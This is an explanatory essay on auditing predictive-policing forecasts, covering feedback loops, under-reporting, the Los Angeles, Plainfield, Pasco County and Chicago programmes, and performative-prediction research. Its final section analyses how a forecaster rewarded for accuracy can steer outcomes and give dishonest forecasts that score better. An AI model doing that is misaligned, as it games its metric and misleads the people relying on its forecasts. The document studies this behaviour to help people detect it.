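In nursing homes and hospitals, a forecast can come true by changing what happens to a patient. A crime forecast can look accurate even if it has no effect on crime, because police send officers to the places it flags, and the crimes those officers find there become the data used to check it.

Most crime forecasts for places mark small squares on a map where the software expects crime during the next shift. Suppose two streets each have ten drug sales a night, and the software marks only one of them. An officer patrols that street and sees three sales. The records then show three crimes on the marked street and none on the other, so the forecast seems to have picked the right street. In the nursing home example, the recorded outcome was accurate, since the woman with the broken hip did leave on day 15, but here the record is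 wrong because it omits 17 of the 20 sales.

How much this matters depends on how the police learn of a crime. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes *reported* incidents, which residents bring to the police, from *discovered* incidents, which officers observe on patrol. A burglary victim can call the police whether or not an officer is nearby, but a drug sale rarely has a victim who wants to call, so the police mostly record the sales they go looking for. An evaluator should ask for separate counts of reported and discovered crimes, because patrols have far more influence over the discovered ones.

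### Drug arrests in Oakland

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, studied drug crime in Oakland, California. To estimate drug use without relying on police data, they combined a 2011 national health survey with a synthetic population, a computer-generated set of residents that matches the city's demographics. By this estimate, drug use was spread fairly evenly across Oakland. In police records from 2010, however, two largely non-white, low-income areas, around West Oakland and International Boulevard, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as places outside them.

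Lum and Isaac then ran the published algorithm of PredPol, one of the largest American vendors, on the police records for each day of 2011. Like a model of earthquake aftershocks, the algorithm raises the forecast for a location after each crime recorded there, and the effect fades with time. It mostly chose places that were already over-represented in the police records. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar in both groups.

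In a second simulation, they assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to its data. The algorithm estimated an increasingly high probability that most crime was in the places it had already chosen. Because the 20% was an assumption, the simulation shows how a feedback loop would work but doesn't show that Oakland had one. Another limitation is that the survey measured drug use, so it could miss real differences in where people sell drugs.

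PredPol has said that it doesn't use drug offences or arrests. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum explained in response that the Oakland data were a version of the police department's crime reports. But crime reports can come from officers as well as residents, and those for drug offences probably come from officers. The Oakland result is therefore good evidence about forecasts of crime that officers discover, but much weaker evidence about forecasts of burglary.

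### An urn model of patrols and records

Ensign and colleagues worked out mathematically what happens when patrols follow past records. Their model has one officer, two districts and an urn of coloured balls:

1. Each ball is a crime record, red for district A and black for district B.
2. Each day the officer draws a ball at random and patrols the district of that colour. A district with 60% of the records therefore gets 60% of the patrols on average.
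3. The officer puts the ball back. If the patrol discovers a crime, the officer also adds a new ball of the same colour.

The model generously assumes that a police patrol discovers crime at the district's true rate. Even so, the officer may never learn how the two districts compare. If their crime rates are equal, the long-run split of patrols is random rather than half and half, and the starting records determine which splits are likely. If each district starts with one record, every split is equally likely.

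If the rates differ even slightly, the district with more crime eventually gets all the patrols. Ensign and colleagues give the example of crime rates of 10% and 11%. To see how this happens, suppose a force makes 1,000 patrols a month and divides them in proportion to the previous month's records, starting with an even split. A patrol discovers a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B, so B really has 52% of the crime. With average luck, the records develop like this:

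| Month | Patrols in A | Patrols in B | Crimes found in A | Crimes found in B | B's forecast share of crime | B's recorded share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50 | 55 | 50% | 52% |
| 2 | 476 | 524 | 48 | 58 | 52% | 55% |
| 3 | 452 | 548 | 45 | 60 | 55% | 57% |
| 12 | 260 | 740 | 26 | 81 | 74% | 76% |
| 25 | 92 | 908 | 9 | 100 | 91% | 92% |

In month 25 the forecast for B is nearly 40 percentage points too high. But it misses the recorded share by less than one point, compared with more than two in month 1, so the accuracy figures have improved.

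How quickly patrols shift depends on how long the software keeps using old records. If it used all past records, starting with 100 for each district, B would get only about 56% of the patrols after two years. The proof concerns where patrols end up, and with such a small difference in crime, getting there might take longer than any police force would keep the software.

#### Discounting discoveries by patrols

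Ensign and colleagues correct the loop by discarding some of the discovered crimes at random, in proportion to each district's share of the patrols. If a district gets 90% of the patrols, the software discards 90% of the crimes discovered there. In month 25 of the example, the software would keep 9.2 of the 99.9 crimes found in B and 8.4 of the 9.2 found in A. B's share of the remaining crimes would then be 52%, which is correct.

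An evaluator with patrol logs can do much the same by dividing the number of crimes discovered by the number of patrols. In month 25, 9.2 crimes in 92 patrols is a rate of 10%, and 99.9 in 908 is 11%. This doesn't work for a district that nobody patrols, and it requires officers to be equally likely to notice a crime in either district. If they search more people per patrol in B, B will still look worse after the correction.

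#### Mixing reported and discovered crimes

Reported crimes limit the loop because they arrive from both districts regardless of where the officer goes. Let *a* and *b* be the crime rates in A and B, *w* the weight given to discovered crimes, and *s* the share of patrols that B gets. If residents report crime at its true rate, patrols settle when new records arrive in the same proportions as the existing ones:

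s = b(1 − w + ws) / [b(1 − w + ws) + a(1 − ws)]

If the software uses only discovered crimes, w is 1, and the only solutions for unequal crime rates are s = 0 and s = 1, so one district ends up with all the patrols. Giving both kinds equal weight stops the runaway, but the district with more crime still gets more than its share. With crime rates of 10% and 11%, B gets 54% of patrols, close to the correct 52%. With rates of 10% and 20%, B gets 73% when it should get 67%.

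Ensign and colleagues also used the Oakland data to simulate patrols in the two areas with the most recorded incidents. The busier area had about 57% of the pair's estimated drug use. When the urn model used only discovered crimes, it sent every patrol to the busier area. The allocations from PredPol's algorithm varied widely between runs. When the researchers filtered its data in the same way, the allocations centred roughly on the right share but remained noisy.

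### Why victims' reports can mislead too

Using only victims' reports removes this loop if patrols don't affect who reports a crime. The forecasts can still be wrong if victims in some districts are less likely to report. Suppose one district has 100 crime victims, of whom 13% tell the police, and another has 50, of whom 33% do. The police receive 13 reports from the first district and about 17 from the second, so the district with fewer victims appears to have more crime.

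Those were the lowest and highest reporting rates in a 2014 survey of Bogotá's 19 urban districts. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, simulated six years of crime to match the survey. They then trained a model similar to PredPol's, once on all the simulated crimes and once on only the reported ones. Each day the model chose 50 one-kilometre squares, about 6% of the city, as hot spots.

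When the model used all crimes, it gave each district about the right number of hot spots. When it used only reported crimes, Usaquén, where 13% of victims report the crime, got a fifth of the hot spots it should have had, while Kennedy, where 28% report, got 26% too many. A square in Rafael Uribe Uribe, where 15% report, needed 2.7 times as much actual crime as one in Kennedy before the model marked it as a hot spot. Poverty alone does not explain the errors, since Usaquén is one of Bogotá's wealthiest districts.

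An accuracy check against later reports would miss this problem, because unreported crimes are missing from both the check and the training data. Akpinar and colleagues tried dividing each district's forecast by its reporting rate. This brought the number of hot spots per district closer to the truth, but the hot spots were often in the wrong squares, because a single multiplier for a whole district cannot locate the unreported crimes within it.

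The simulation left out any effect of patrols on crime or reporting, but real reporting may depend on how the police behave. Akpinar and colleagues cite a Milwaukee study in which residents, especially in Black neighbourhoods, became far less likely to report crime after news of police violence against an unarmed Black man. If patrols prompted by a forecast damage trust in the police, reports may fall even though crime does not. The police also decide which reports to record (*Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models*, 2024), so an evaluator should check both for crimes that residents don't report and for reports that the police don't record.

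### Field trials in Los Angeles

The strongest evidence in favour of place forecasts comes from experiments with real patrols. *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) reports a test of PredPol's method in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between 2011 and 2013. Each day the software and a crime analyst separately mapped 20 squares, each 150 metres across, for each shift. A random draw decided which map officers received, and neither officers nor their commanders knew that there were two kinds. The trial covered 510 days and targeted burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, which victims can report themselves.

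The more time officers spent in the software's squares, the less crime there was across the division. Mohler and colleagues estimated a 7.4% reduction at the average level of patrol. The estimated reduction for the analysts' squares was about half as large and could have been due to chance. Two of the seven researchers had co-founded PredPol, and five held stock in it.

The random draw determined which map officers used, but how long they patrolled its squares depended on their spare time. On a day with many burglaries, they would have more calls to answer and less free time, so crime and patrol time would move in opposite directions even if the patrols prevented nothing. Comparing crime on days with each map avoids this problem. The Foothill division had 346 target crimes on the 62 days with the software's map and 347 on the 62 days with the analyst's. In North Hollywood, the daily averages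 were 8.7 with the software's map and 8.9 with the analyst's. These counts are too small to rule out a modest benefit, but they don't show one clearly.

CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that reviews crime programmes, describes the difference between the software and the analysts as statistically significant. But Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, acknowledge that the estimates were too imprecise to conclude that the software reduced crime more than the analysts did.

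The trial is more informative about accuracy, because it included forecasts that officers never saw. In two divisions of the Kent police in England, the researchers hid all the forecasts from patrol officers. The software's squares captured 9.8% and 6.8% of target crimes, compared with 6.8% and 4.0% for the analyst's. In the Southwest division of Los Angeles, the software captured 4.7% of crimes on days when its map stayed hidden and 3.9% on days when officers used it. If officers had mainly been discovering extra crimes in the squares, the share should have been higher on the days they used the map. Deterrence could explain the fall, but the difference is between 46 crimes and 38, which could easily be chance.

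Other trials also give little sign of a discovery loop for these types of crime. According to Akpinar and colleagues, an experiment in Pittsburgh reported 34% less serious violent crime in temporary hot spots and only four arrests in 20,000 patrols, probably too few to distort the next forecast. An experiment in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no statistical evidence that crime fell.

#### The test for biased arrests

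Brantingham and colleagues re-examined the Los Angeles trial to see whether the software had changed whom the police arrested. After adjusting for the number of days, they found that the three divisions made 5,470 arrests on days with the analysts' maps and 5,325 on days with the software's. The shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly.

Arrests inside the marked squares nearly doubled, from 169 to 326. The researchers attribute the increase to the higher crime there, since arrests per recorded crime were similar or lower. But if those crime records include offences that officers discovered, extra discoveries would raise both arrests and recorded crimes, and would not be visible in the ratio.

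Brantingham and colleagues compared software with human analysts, so their study could not detect a bias that both shared. They also had no data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest, and they say their study cannot determine whether arrests in general were biased. The study did not test the Oakland loop either, because the software learned from reported burglaries and thefts, not arrests. The researchers warn that the results might be worse for software that used arrests or offences that police have discretion to pursue.

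### Why the failure in Plainfield was visible

Plainfield, New Jersey, provided a clearer test of accuracy because its police ignored the forecasts. The Markup, a technology news outlet, obtained forecasts that Geolitica (called PredPol until 2021) made for the city between February and December 2018. Its article *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) reports that fewer than 100 of 23,631 forecasts, under half a percent, matched a crime of the right type in the right place and shift.

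The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) breaks down the two largest categories:

| Type of crime | Forecasts issued | Forecasts that matched a report | Reported crimes that the forecasts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery or aggravated assault | 5,766 | 0.6% | 20 of 139 |
| Burglary | 10,141 | 0.1% | 8 of 116 |

The success rate makes the software look somewhat worse than it was. Geolitica issued 80 forecasts a day, while Plainfield recorded only about one crime a day of the types the software forecast. If each of the 336 crimes had matched one forecast, the success rate would still have been only 1.4%. The share of crimes that matched a forecast is a fairer measure, and it was also low, at 34 of 336, or 10%. The Markup used slightly larger squares than Geolitica did, which if anything made the software look better.

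During the relevant shifts, officers entered only 129 of the 23,760 squares that Geolitica marked, and officials said those visits were coincidences. The Markup excluded those squares, so it measured something very close to what would have happened without the forecasts. If officers had patrolled most of the squares, Geolitica could have said that a patrol had deterred each missing crime. As with the hospital warning systems, nobody could then have told from the records alone whether a forecast was useful.

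A looser definition of success would also have hidden the failure. When The Markup counted any type of crime report as a match, the success rate rose to 18%. Plainfield's reports included drug possession and drinking in public, which a patrol can easily discover, and they didn't show whether an officer or a resident had reported each incident. If officers had followed the map, they could have raised the rate by recording such offences in the marked squares.

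With 80 forecasts a day, a few striking successes are also likely. Geolitica's website quoted a Plainfield sergeant praising a forecast that came within ten feet of a restaurant robbery. The captain who spoke to The Markup didn't recognize the incident and said the department had barely used the software, if at all.

### Place forecasts in 2025 and 2026

It is hard to tell from public sources which police forces still use place forecasts. Geolitica planned to close at the end of 2023 and move its customers to a patrol platform run by SoundThinking, formerly ShotSpotter. SoundThinking told The Markup that it had not bought Geolitica's crime-forecasting code. A contract is also weak evidence that a force uses forecasts. The police in San Ramon, California, bought a Geolitica package without automated forecasts, and Plainfield paid for forecasts but says it never used them to direct patrols.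 In July 2026 the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* still described predictive policing as among the most debated strategies in its series. An evaluator would need to compare a force's patrol logs with its forecast maps to find out whether it uses them.

Newer research still relies on simulations and laboratory tasks. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) models Baltimore and lists some important simplifications. It treats the police database as a complete record of crime and ignores any effect of patrols on crime, including deterrence. It also gives every neighbourhood the same reporting rate, which leaves out the differences in reporting that distorted the forecasts for Bogotá.

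Even a forecast that corrects for reporting may not change where officers go. *Police Officers Neglect Data Selection in Crime Predictions* (González, De Martini and colleagues, 2025, preliminary draft) reports an experiment with 182 Colombian police captains. The captains saw how many crimes residents had reported in two fictitious neighbourhoods, could check what share of crimes people report in each, and had to choose the one with more crime. For example, 120 reports at a reporting rate of 75% imply 160 crimes, while 100 reports at 50% imply 200. The captains chose correctly 77% of the time when the reporting rates made no difference to the answer, but only 41% when they did. Advice from an algorithm that adjusted for reporting rates did not help on average, because the captains who most needed it overrode it.

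*Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (November 2026) proposes a way to audit crime records. The method compares each area's pattern of reports with those of similar areas and flags the ones that don't fit. The paper cautions that an unusual pattern is not an estimate of how much crime is missing from the records. The method could also miss under-reporting that similar areas share. If residents of ten comparable neighbourhoods all distrust the police and rarely call them, each neighbourhood's records will look normal beside the other nine.

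## Auditing lists of people predicted to offend

Officers sent to a street by a crime forecast may meet anyone or no one. Some police forces have instead scored people and sent officers to the homes of those they judged most likely to offend. In the programmes closest to a quota, managers count the visits. Each visit gives officers a chance to find an offence, even though nobody orders them to make the forecast come true. A resulting citation or arrest then looks like evidence that the score was right.

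### How Pasco County chose its "prolific offenders"

Chris Nocco became sheriff of Pasco County, Florida, in 2011 and promised to stop crime before it happened. McGrory and Bedi (2020) reconstructed his programme in *Targeted*, a Tampa Bay Times investigation, using the office's manual, dispatch logs, body-camera video and interviews.

People gained points each time deputies arrested them, even if prosecutors dropped the charges, and each time they were a suspect. Their scores rose further if they missed a court date, violated probation or appeared in five or more police reports, even as a witness or victim. Every three months a computer used these scores to produce a pool of candidates, and analysts picked about 100 by hand. CAIR Florida's *Petition for Writ of Mandamus* (2022), filed by a civil rights group seeking the programme's records, puts the pool at about 1,800 people in one period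 and says monitoring lasted at least two years. Because analysts made the final choice, the list's accuracy was not the same as the score's.

In a memo to the newspaper, the Pasco Sheriff's Office (2020) said the list focused heavily on what it called the "Big Four" crimes, which include home burglary and car theft. It cited a teenager with 12 arrests who was not on the list because those arrests mainly involved domestic incidents or drugs.

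Deputies visited the people on the list, which the office called "prolific offender checks". Its manuals required at least one a month, according to the sheriff's 2023 court filing, *Defendant Sheriff Nocco's Second Amended Motion for Summary Judgment on All Claims*, but no written policy covered how deputies should behave. At that minimum, 100 people would receive 1,200 visits a year. Deputies made more than 12,500 checks in the five years from September 2015, or about 2,500 a year, according to dispatch logs, though that total may include visits to people on the office's other target lists. The office confirmed that deputies checked on one teenager 24 times in the first half of 2017.

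Some visits led to offences that nobody would otherwise have recorded. Deputies fined one target's mother $2,500 for keeping five chickens. They arrested another target's father, Robert Jones, after looking through a window and seeing his son's 17-year-old friend smoking. Prosecutors dropped the charges, but nine days later deputies arrested Jones again for missing a court hearing about a code citation. Jones said he had never received the citation, while the sheriff's lawyers said he knew about the hearing. He later told FOX 13 News (*Pasco Sheriff's Office settles lawsuit over controversial data-driven policing program*) that deputies visited hundreds of times in a year and arrested his son 16 times. Each of those arrests would have raised his son's score, whatever the reason for it.

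### Pressure to produce visits and citations

The evidence that managers pushed deputies to make these visits is mostly testimony. Chris Starnes, a former lieutenant, told McGrory and Bedi that his superiors wanted to know at the end of every shift how many checks his squad had done. James Steffens, a former captain, said that deputies who visited too few targets, and their supervisors, could lose special assignments or have to work far from home.

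Royce Rodgers, a former corporal on a team dedicated to the programme, described its work as "directed harassment". He said a captain told him to make targets want to move. If a family wouldn't talk, he said, his team looked for code violations and even measured the grass. If someone then failed to pay a fine, a court might issue an arrest warrant. Rodgers also said his team didn't always log its visits, so the official count may be too low.

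All three men had resigned and were suing the sheriff's office, which denied their claims. But some records support parts of their accounts. In body-camera video from 2016, a deputy told Tammy Heilman, a target's mother, that deputies had instructions "from the top down" to enforce every violation by people in households where someone was committing crimes. Wilson (2024), in *Case Closed*, quotes an internal email in which a deputy wrote that "the goal is to get them to move away or go to prison". He also describes a performance review in which a deputy said his main accomplishment was helping to get people evicted from thirteen addresses, and his supervisor praised him. Wilson works for the Institute for Justice, which represented Heilman, Jones and two others in a lawsuit against the sheriff, so he had reason to choose the most damaging documents. Still, the review shows that at least one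 supervisor rewarded a deputy for what happened to people on the list.

Of the 21 families that McGrory and Bedi interviewed, the parents in two had no complaints and appreciated the deputies' help with their teenagers. A parent in a third family said he wasn't bothered.

### The sheriff's answer and the settlement

The sheriff's office said that the programme relied on objective data and that the newspaper had portrayed ordinary police work as harassment. It pointed out that some of the disputed visits concerned probation or specific crimes. Its memo defended the programme by listing the later arrests of several people whom deputies had targeted. The memo also described a burglary suspect's associate who died during another burglary, said that such reoffending was "not surprising", and called this a premise of the programme.

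Some of those later arrests are better evidence than others of whether the score was right. The teenager whom deputies checked 24 times faced several burglary charges, and victims usually report burglaries. An arrest for overgrown grass or for resisting a deputy during a check is much weaker evidence.

The memo also credited the programme with a 35.6% fall in property crime between 2011 and 2019. McGrory and Bedi found that property crime fell by a similar amount across the seven largest police jurisdictions nearby, and that violent crime rose only in Pasco. In any case, a fall in crime would be evidence about the programme's effect, not about whether the score had picked the right people.

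The lawsuit ended without a finding on either question. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida held in its August 2024 *Order* that the written policies were not unconstitutional on their face. It left for trial whether deputies had made a custom of violating people's rights, because the parties disagreed about what had happened during the visits. The court dismissed some claims, including one that the programme was so arbitrary that it "shocks the conscience".

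The two sides settled for $105,000 in December 2024, shortly before the trial. The *Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024) states that checks at the plaintiffs' homes went beyond the ordinary licence to knock on someone's door and interfered with family relationships and the plaintiffs' liberty. The sheriff also promised not to bring back a similar programme. The agreement says that the sheriff denies liability and that it is a compromise of disputed claims, although Wilson reported it as an admission that the programme violated the Constitution. An evaluator can rely on it as an agreed description of some of the visits, but it is not a court's finding and does not mention the accuracy of the predictions.

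By then the programme had ended. According to the sheriff, checks fell from 229 in 2021 to two in 2022. In January 2023 the office began identifying "focused offenders" without an objective score, which would make any new forecast harder to audit.

### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

In March 2013 the Chicago Police Department made a list of the 426 people it considered most at risk of gun violence. The first version of its model predicted who would become a homicide *victim*. For each person, it counted how many of the people arrested with them had later been killed, and how many had been arrested with someone else who was later killed.

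Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, evaluated this first version for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. District commanders were supposed to answer for the list at regular performance meetings, but it did not come up in more than two-thirds of the presentations the researchers observed at those meetings. Commanders received little guidance and mostly told officers to make contact with the people listed. The pressure was therefore much weaker than the pressure the former Pasco deputies described.

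To estimate what would have happened without the list, the researchers began with 17,754 people who were not on it but had at least one arrest link to a homicide victim. They gave more weight to those who most resembled the listed people in age, race, arrest history, police contact and risk score. The weighted comparison group was equivalent to 273 people. The listed group still had a higher average risk score, 269 against 209, so the researchers adjusted for that difference. Unrecorded differences, such as what officers had heard about someone, could remain.

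| Outcome over the next year | Estimated likelihood for listed people, relative to the comparison group | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Victim of a shooting | 0.80 | No |
| Victim of a murder | 1.04 | No |
| Arrested for murder | 1.57 | No |
| Arrested for a shooting | 2.88 | Yes |
| Arrested for anything | 1.22 | No |
| Had at least one police contact recorded on a card | 1.48 | Yes |

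The list did not measurably protect anyone from being shot, but the people on it were nearly three times as likely as the matched group to be arrested for a shooting. This estimate rests on only nine arrests among the 426 and five in the matched group. Based on the study's standard error, a plausible range for the true ratio is about 1.2 to 6.7.

Saunders and colleagues found that extra contact with officers accounted for almost none of the difference. The police explained it by saying that after a shooting, they looked through the list for possible suspects. If so, being on the list could lead to someone's arrest even if officers had never visited them. The researchers thought it more likely that the list had helped police catch people who really had shot someone than that it had caused extra shootings. But a comparable person who was not on the list might have committed the same crime and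 escaped notice.

#### What an arrest count would have shown

If the department had measured the list's accuracy by counting arrests for shootings, the people on it would have seemed more than four times as likely to shoot someone as the 17,754 others. Police arrested 2.1% of the listed people for a shooting, compared with 0.5% of the others. Part of that gap reflects real differences in risk, and part probably reflects the police looking for suspects on the list.

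A combined measure would have made this problem harder to see. Of the 426 people, 29 (6.8%) became shooting victims or were arrested for a shooting. If being listed multiplied arrests by 2.88, only about three of the nine arrests would have happened without the list, and the total would have been about 23 (5.4%), assuming that nobody was both a victim and an arrestee. The model's developers later reported that 29% of the top 400 people on a newer version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. An auditor would need separate counts of people shot and people arrested to interpret that figure.

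The police had recorded the date of the shooting for only five of the nine arrests, and one of those five shootings happened before the list existed. An auditor who went by the date of arrest would count that arrest as a success, even though an earlier crime cannot show that a forecast of future violence was correct.

According to mathbabe's *Chicago's "Heat List" predicts arrests, doesn't protect people or deter crime* (2016), the department also defended its list by citing the share of arrested people who were on it. A department can raise that share by making the list longer. The original list of 426 people included three of the following year's 405 homicide victims (under 1%), whereas a list of everyone with a criminal history would have included 79%.

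#### The inspector general's review

Later versions were much longer. By July 2018 nearly 400,000 people had a score, including everyone the police had arrested in the four years before the calculation. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) found the scores unreliable for practical use, partly because the department had not updated them between August 2016 and January 2019. Neither the department nor RAND had evaluated versions two to five. When RAND published its study of the first version, the department announced it was already using the fifth.

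The review also described several ways a score could affect later records. The department started mentioning scores in arrest reports in 2015, and commanders may have used them to select people for a programme of tougher prosecution. Someone officially warned because of a score could face harsher charges if arrested again. The fifth version counted arrests for drugs, weapons and violence even without a conviction, so an arrest prompted by the list could raise the next score. The department ended the programme on November 1, 2019.

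### How to audit a list of people

An audit should start with police contacts, because arrests are hard to interpret without them. The auditor needs to know how often officers met each person and whether the list, a call from the public or a probation order prompted each meeting. In Pasco, the court noted that deputies often went to the plaintiffs' homes because someone had called about a crime. Dispatch logs and body-camera video can help fill gaps in official counts like the one Rodgers described. Saunders and colleagues warned of the opposite problem in Chicago, where officers may simply have filled in more contact cards for people on the list.

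The auditor can then separate outcomes by how much the police influence them:

| Recorded outcome | Influence of police contact |
|---|---|
| Arrest for resisting a deputy during a check | Could not happen without the check |
| Citation for long grass | Usually depends on an officer looking for it |
| Arrest for carrying drugs or a weapon | Often depends on a stop or search |
| Arrest for a burglary that a victim reported | The crime happens without the police, but they decide whom to suspect |
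| Gunshot wound treated in hospital | The record doesn't depend on whom the police suspect |

The last outcome is the most independent, but it measures who gets shot rather than who shoots. For burglary, an auditor could limit the count to cases in which a fingerprint or a witness identified the suspect before anyone consulted the list.

#### Comparing people on either side of the cut-off

As with nursing-home forecasts that jump at a cut-off, an auditor can compare people just either side of the score that puts someone on the list. Suppose a force lists everyone with a score of 50 or more, and an auditor follows 200 people on each side for a year:

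| | Just above the cut-off | Just below the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Police contacts | 4,800 | 400 |
| People arrested or cited for something an officer noticed | 60 | 10 |
| People charged with a burglary that a victim reported | 20 | 20 |
| Total, if nobody appears twice | 80 (40%) | 30 (15%) |

The burglary figures are identical, so the whole difference between the totals comes from offences that officers noticed. An auditor who used only the totals would miss this and conclude that the listed people were far more likely to offend. Officers also found fewer offenders per contact among the listed people, about one in 80 (60 in 4,800) compared with one in 40 for the others.

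The list may have affected burglary even if the burglary figures are equal. Visits might have deterred ten people while a search of the list for suspects added ten charges, so the auditor also needs to know how the police identified each suspect.

This comparison, which statisticians call a *regression discontinuity design*, requires the force to follow its own cut-off. Chicago planned to list the top 20 people in each district and everyone with the maximum score, but staff then changed the selection by hand. Saunders and colleagues therefore could not use the method, and used the weighted comparison group instead. Pasco's analysts also chose by hand, so the person ranked 100th and the person ranked 101st may have differed in ways the score didn't capture.

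To test the score separately from the effect of being listed, an auditor would study people with a wide range of scores who received no visits prompted by the list. Pasco had many such people, because about 1,700 of the 1,800 in its pool were not on the list at any one time. The auditor would have to exclude anyone whom deputies were still visiting because of an earlier list. If the remaining people with higher scores more often committed burglaries that victims reported, the score had some ability to rank people. That result might not apply to the 100 people whom analysts picked for the list.

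#### Checking whether contact feeds the next score

An auditor should also recalculate each score without the entries that resulted from being on the list. Suppose an arrest adds 10 points for three years and the cut-off is 30. A boy joins the list after three burglary arrests. Deputies later check on him because he is on the list, and they arrest him for shoving one of them. When his oldest burglary arrest expires, he still has 30 points and stays on the list. Without the shoving arrest, he would have 20 points and come off it.

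Pasco's scoring had several such routes. A check could lead to an arrest, and a citation could lead to a missed court date. After their visits, deputies also entered information about targets' friends and relatives. An auditor would need to find out whether reports from the checks counted toward the five that raised someone's score.

The auditor can also test what happened after the checks ended. If the checks had been producing arrests, then arrests for offences that officers noticed should have fallen sharply among formerly listed people by 2022, while burglaries that victims reported need not have changed. The pandemic also disrupted crime and policing in those years, so the auditor would need to compare formerly listed people with similar people who had never been on the list.

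Most of this requires individual records. CAIR Florida asked for each person's score and its components, without names, but the sheriff's office refused, mainly arguing that these were active intelligence and investigative records. According to Southern Legal Counsel, which led the case, a Florida appeals court later ruled that the office had broken public-records law by withholding documents about the programme.

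### A British research project on predicting homicide

In April 2025 the campaign group Statewatch published documents about a British Ministry of Justice study originally called the "homicide prediction project". The ministry said the work was for research only and used data on people with at least one criminal conviction. Statewatch said the documents showed that police would also share data about people without convictions, including victims. Officials denied this. Statewatch also argued that a model built on police records would reproduce the bias in them.

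As long as only researchers see the scores, they can check them against later events without the scores influencing visits or arrests. This check would become much harder once probation officers saw the scores. If officers supervised high-scoring people more closely, they would discover more breaches among them, which could make the scores look more accurate than they were.

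## Testing whether a forecaster rewarded for accuracy will steer outcomes

In the cases so far, outcomes moved toward forecasts because managers, doctors or police officers acted on them. This can also happen without a quota, when a developer trains or chooses a model for its accuracy on outcomes that the model influences. Suppose a company tests two versions of a tool that forecasts how long nursing-home patients will stay. Both make the same forecasts, but one also reminds staff as the forecast discharge date approaches, so more patients leave on that date. That version has the lower recorded error, so a company that keeps whichever version scores better will keep the reminders, even if nobody there intends to change how long patients stay.

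### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split a new model's error after deployment into two parts:

error after deployment = error on current data + change in error caused by deployment

The current data were collected while the old model was in use. Learning reduces the first part by fitting existing outcomes better, and steering reduces the second by changing the outcomes.

Suppose the chance of an event is 0.1 + 0.8p when a forecaster announces a probability of p. If the forecaster announces 0.5, the forecast matches the true chance, and its squared error is 0.25 whether or not the event happens. If the forecaster announces 1, the true chance is 0.9, so the forecast is 0.1 too high. But its squared error is 0 nine times out of ten and 1 the rest of the time, which averages only 0.10. Announcing 0 gives the same average.

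The table splits the error for a forecaster that replaces one who always announced 0.5:

| Announced probability | Actual chance | Error on current data | Change caused by deployment | Error after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.66 | 0.29 | −0.06 | 0.23 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.41 | −0.26 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | −0.40 | 0.10 |

The only correct announcement, 0.5, has the highest expected squared error after deployment. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) explain this kind of result in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* by writing the expected squared error as (p − q)² + q(1 − q), where p is the forecast and q is the actual chance. (p − q)² measures how wrong the forecast is, and q(1 − q) measures how unpredictable the event is. Announcing 1 instead of 0.5 raises the first term from 0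 to 0.01 but cuts the second from 0.25 to 0.09, so the total falls from 0.25 to 0.10.

### What accuracy scores reward

Squared error is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. That guarantee assumes the forecast doesn't affect the event. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues study what happens without this assumption. They count a forecast as honest if it matches what the forecaster believes will happen once the forecast is announced.

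For every strictly proper scoring rule, there are provably situations where an honest forecast exists but a dishonest one scores better. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest. An honest forecast can have the best score only if changing it slightly would make the event neither more nor less predictable, which would be a coincidence.

How far a forecaster must misreport an event's chance to get the best score depends on how strongly the forecast affects the event. If each percentage point of forecast moves the chance by half a point, the gap can reach 25 points, where the forecaster announces 100% for an event that happens 75% of the time. With stronger influence the gap shrinks, because the outcome follows the forecast more closely. It is at most 10 points when each point of forecast moves the chance by 0.8 points, as in the example above, and zero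 when the chance moves one for one. Checking calibration is therefore a poor way to detect steering where the forecaster has the most influence.

Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 settings with five possible outcomes. On average, the best-scoring forecast was a distance of 0.10 from the actual probabilities, roughly the result of moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another.

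For events with two outcomes, they found scoring rules that make the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as the designer likes. But these rules need very unequal stakes. A human forecaster might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of two-thirds and a few cents near one-half, and a model trained this way might predict poorly where the stakes are low. For three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to honest. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had earlier proposed a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate in a model of two-outcome events with audits.

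Honesty does not remove every problem either. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a bank where forecasting a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a run makes that the actual chance. All three forecasts are honest, but the expected squared error is 0.24 at 60% and only 0.09 at 10% or 90%. A forecaster judged on squared error therefore has reason to avoid 60%, but is equally rewarded for forecasting 10%, which probably saves the bank, and 90%, which probably ruins it.

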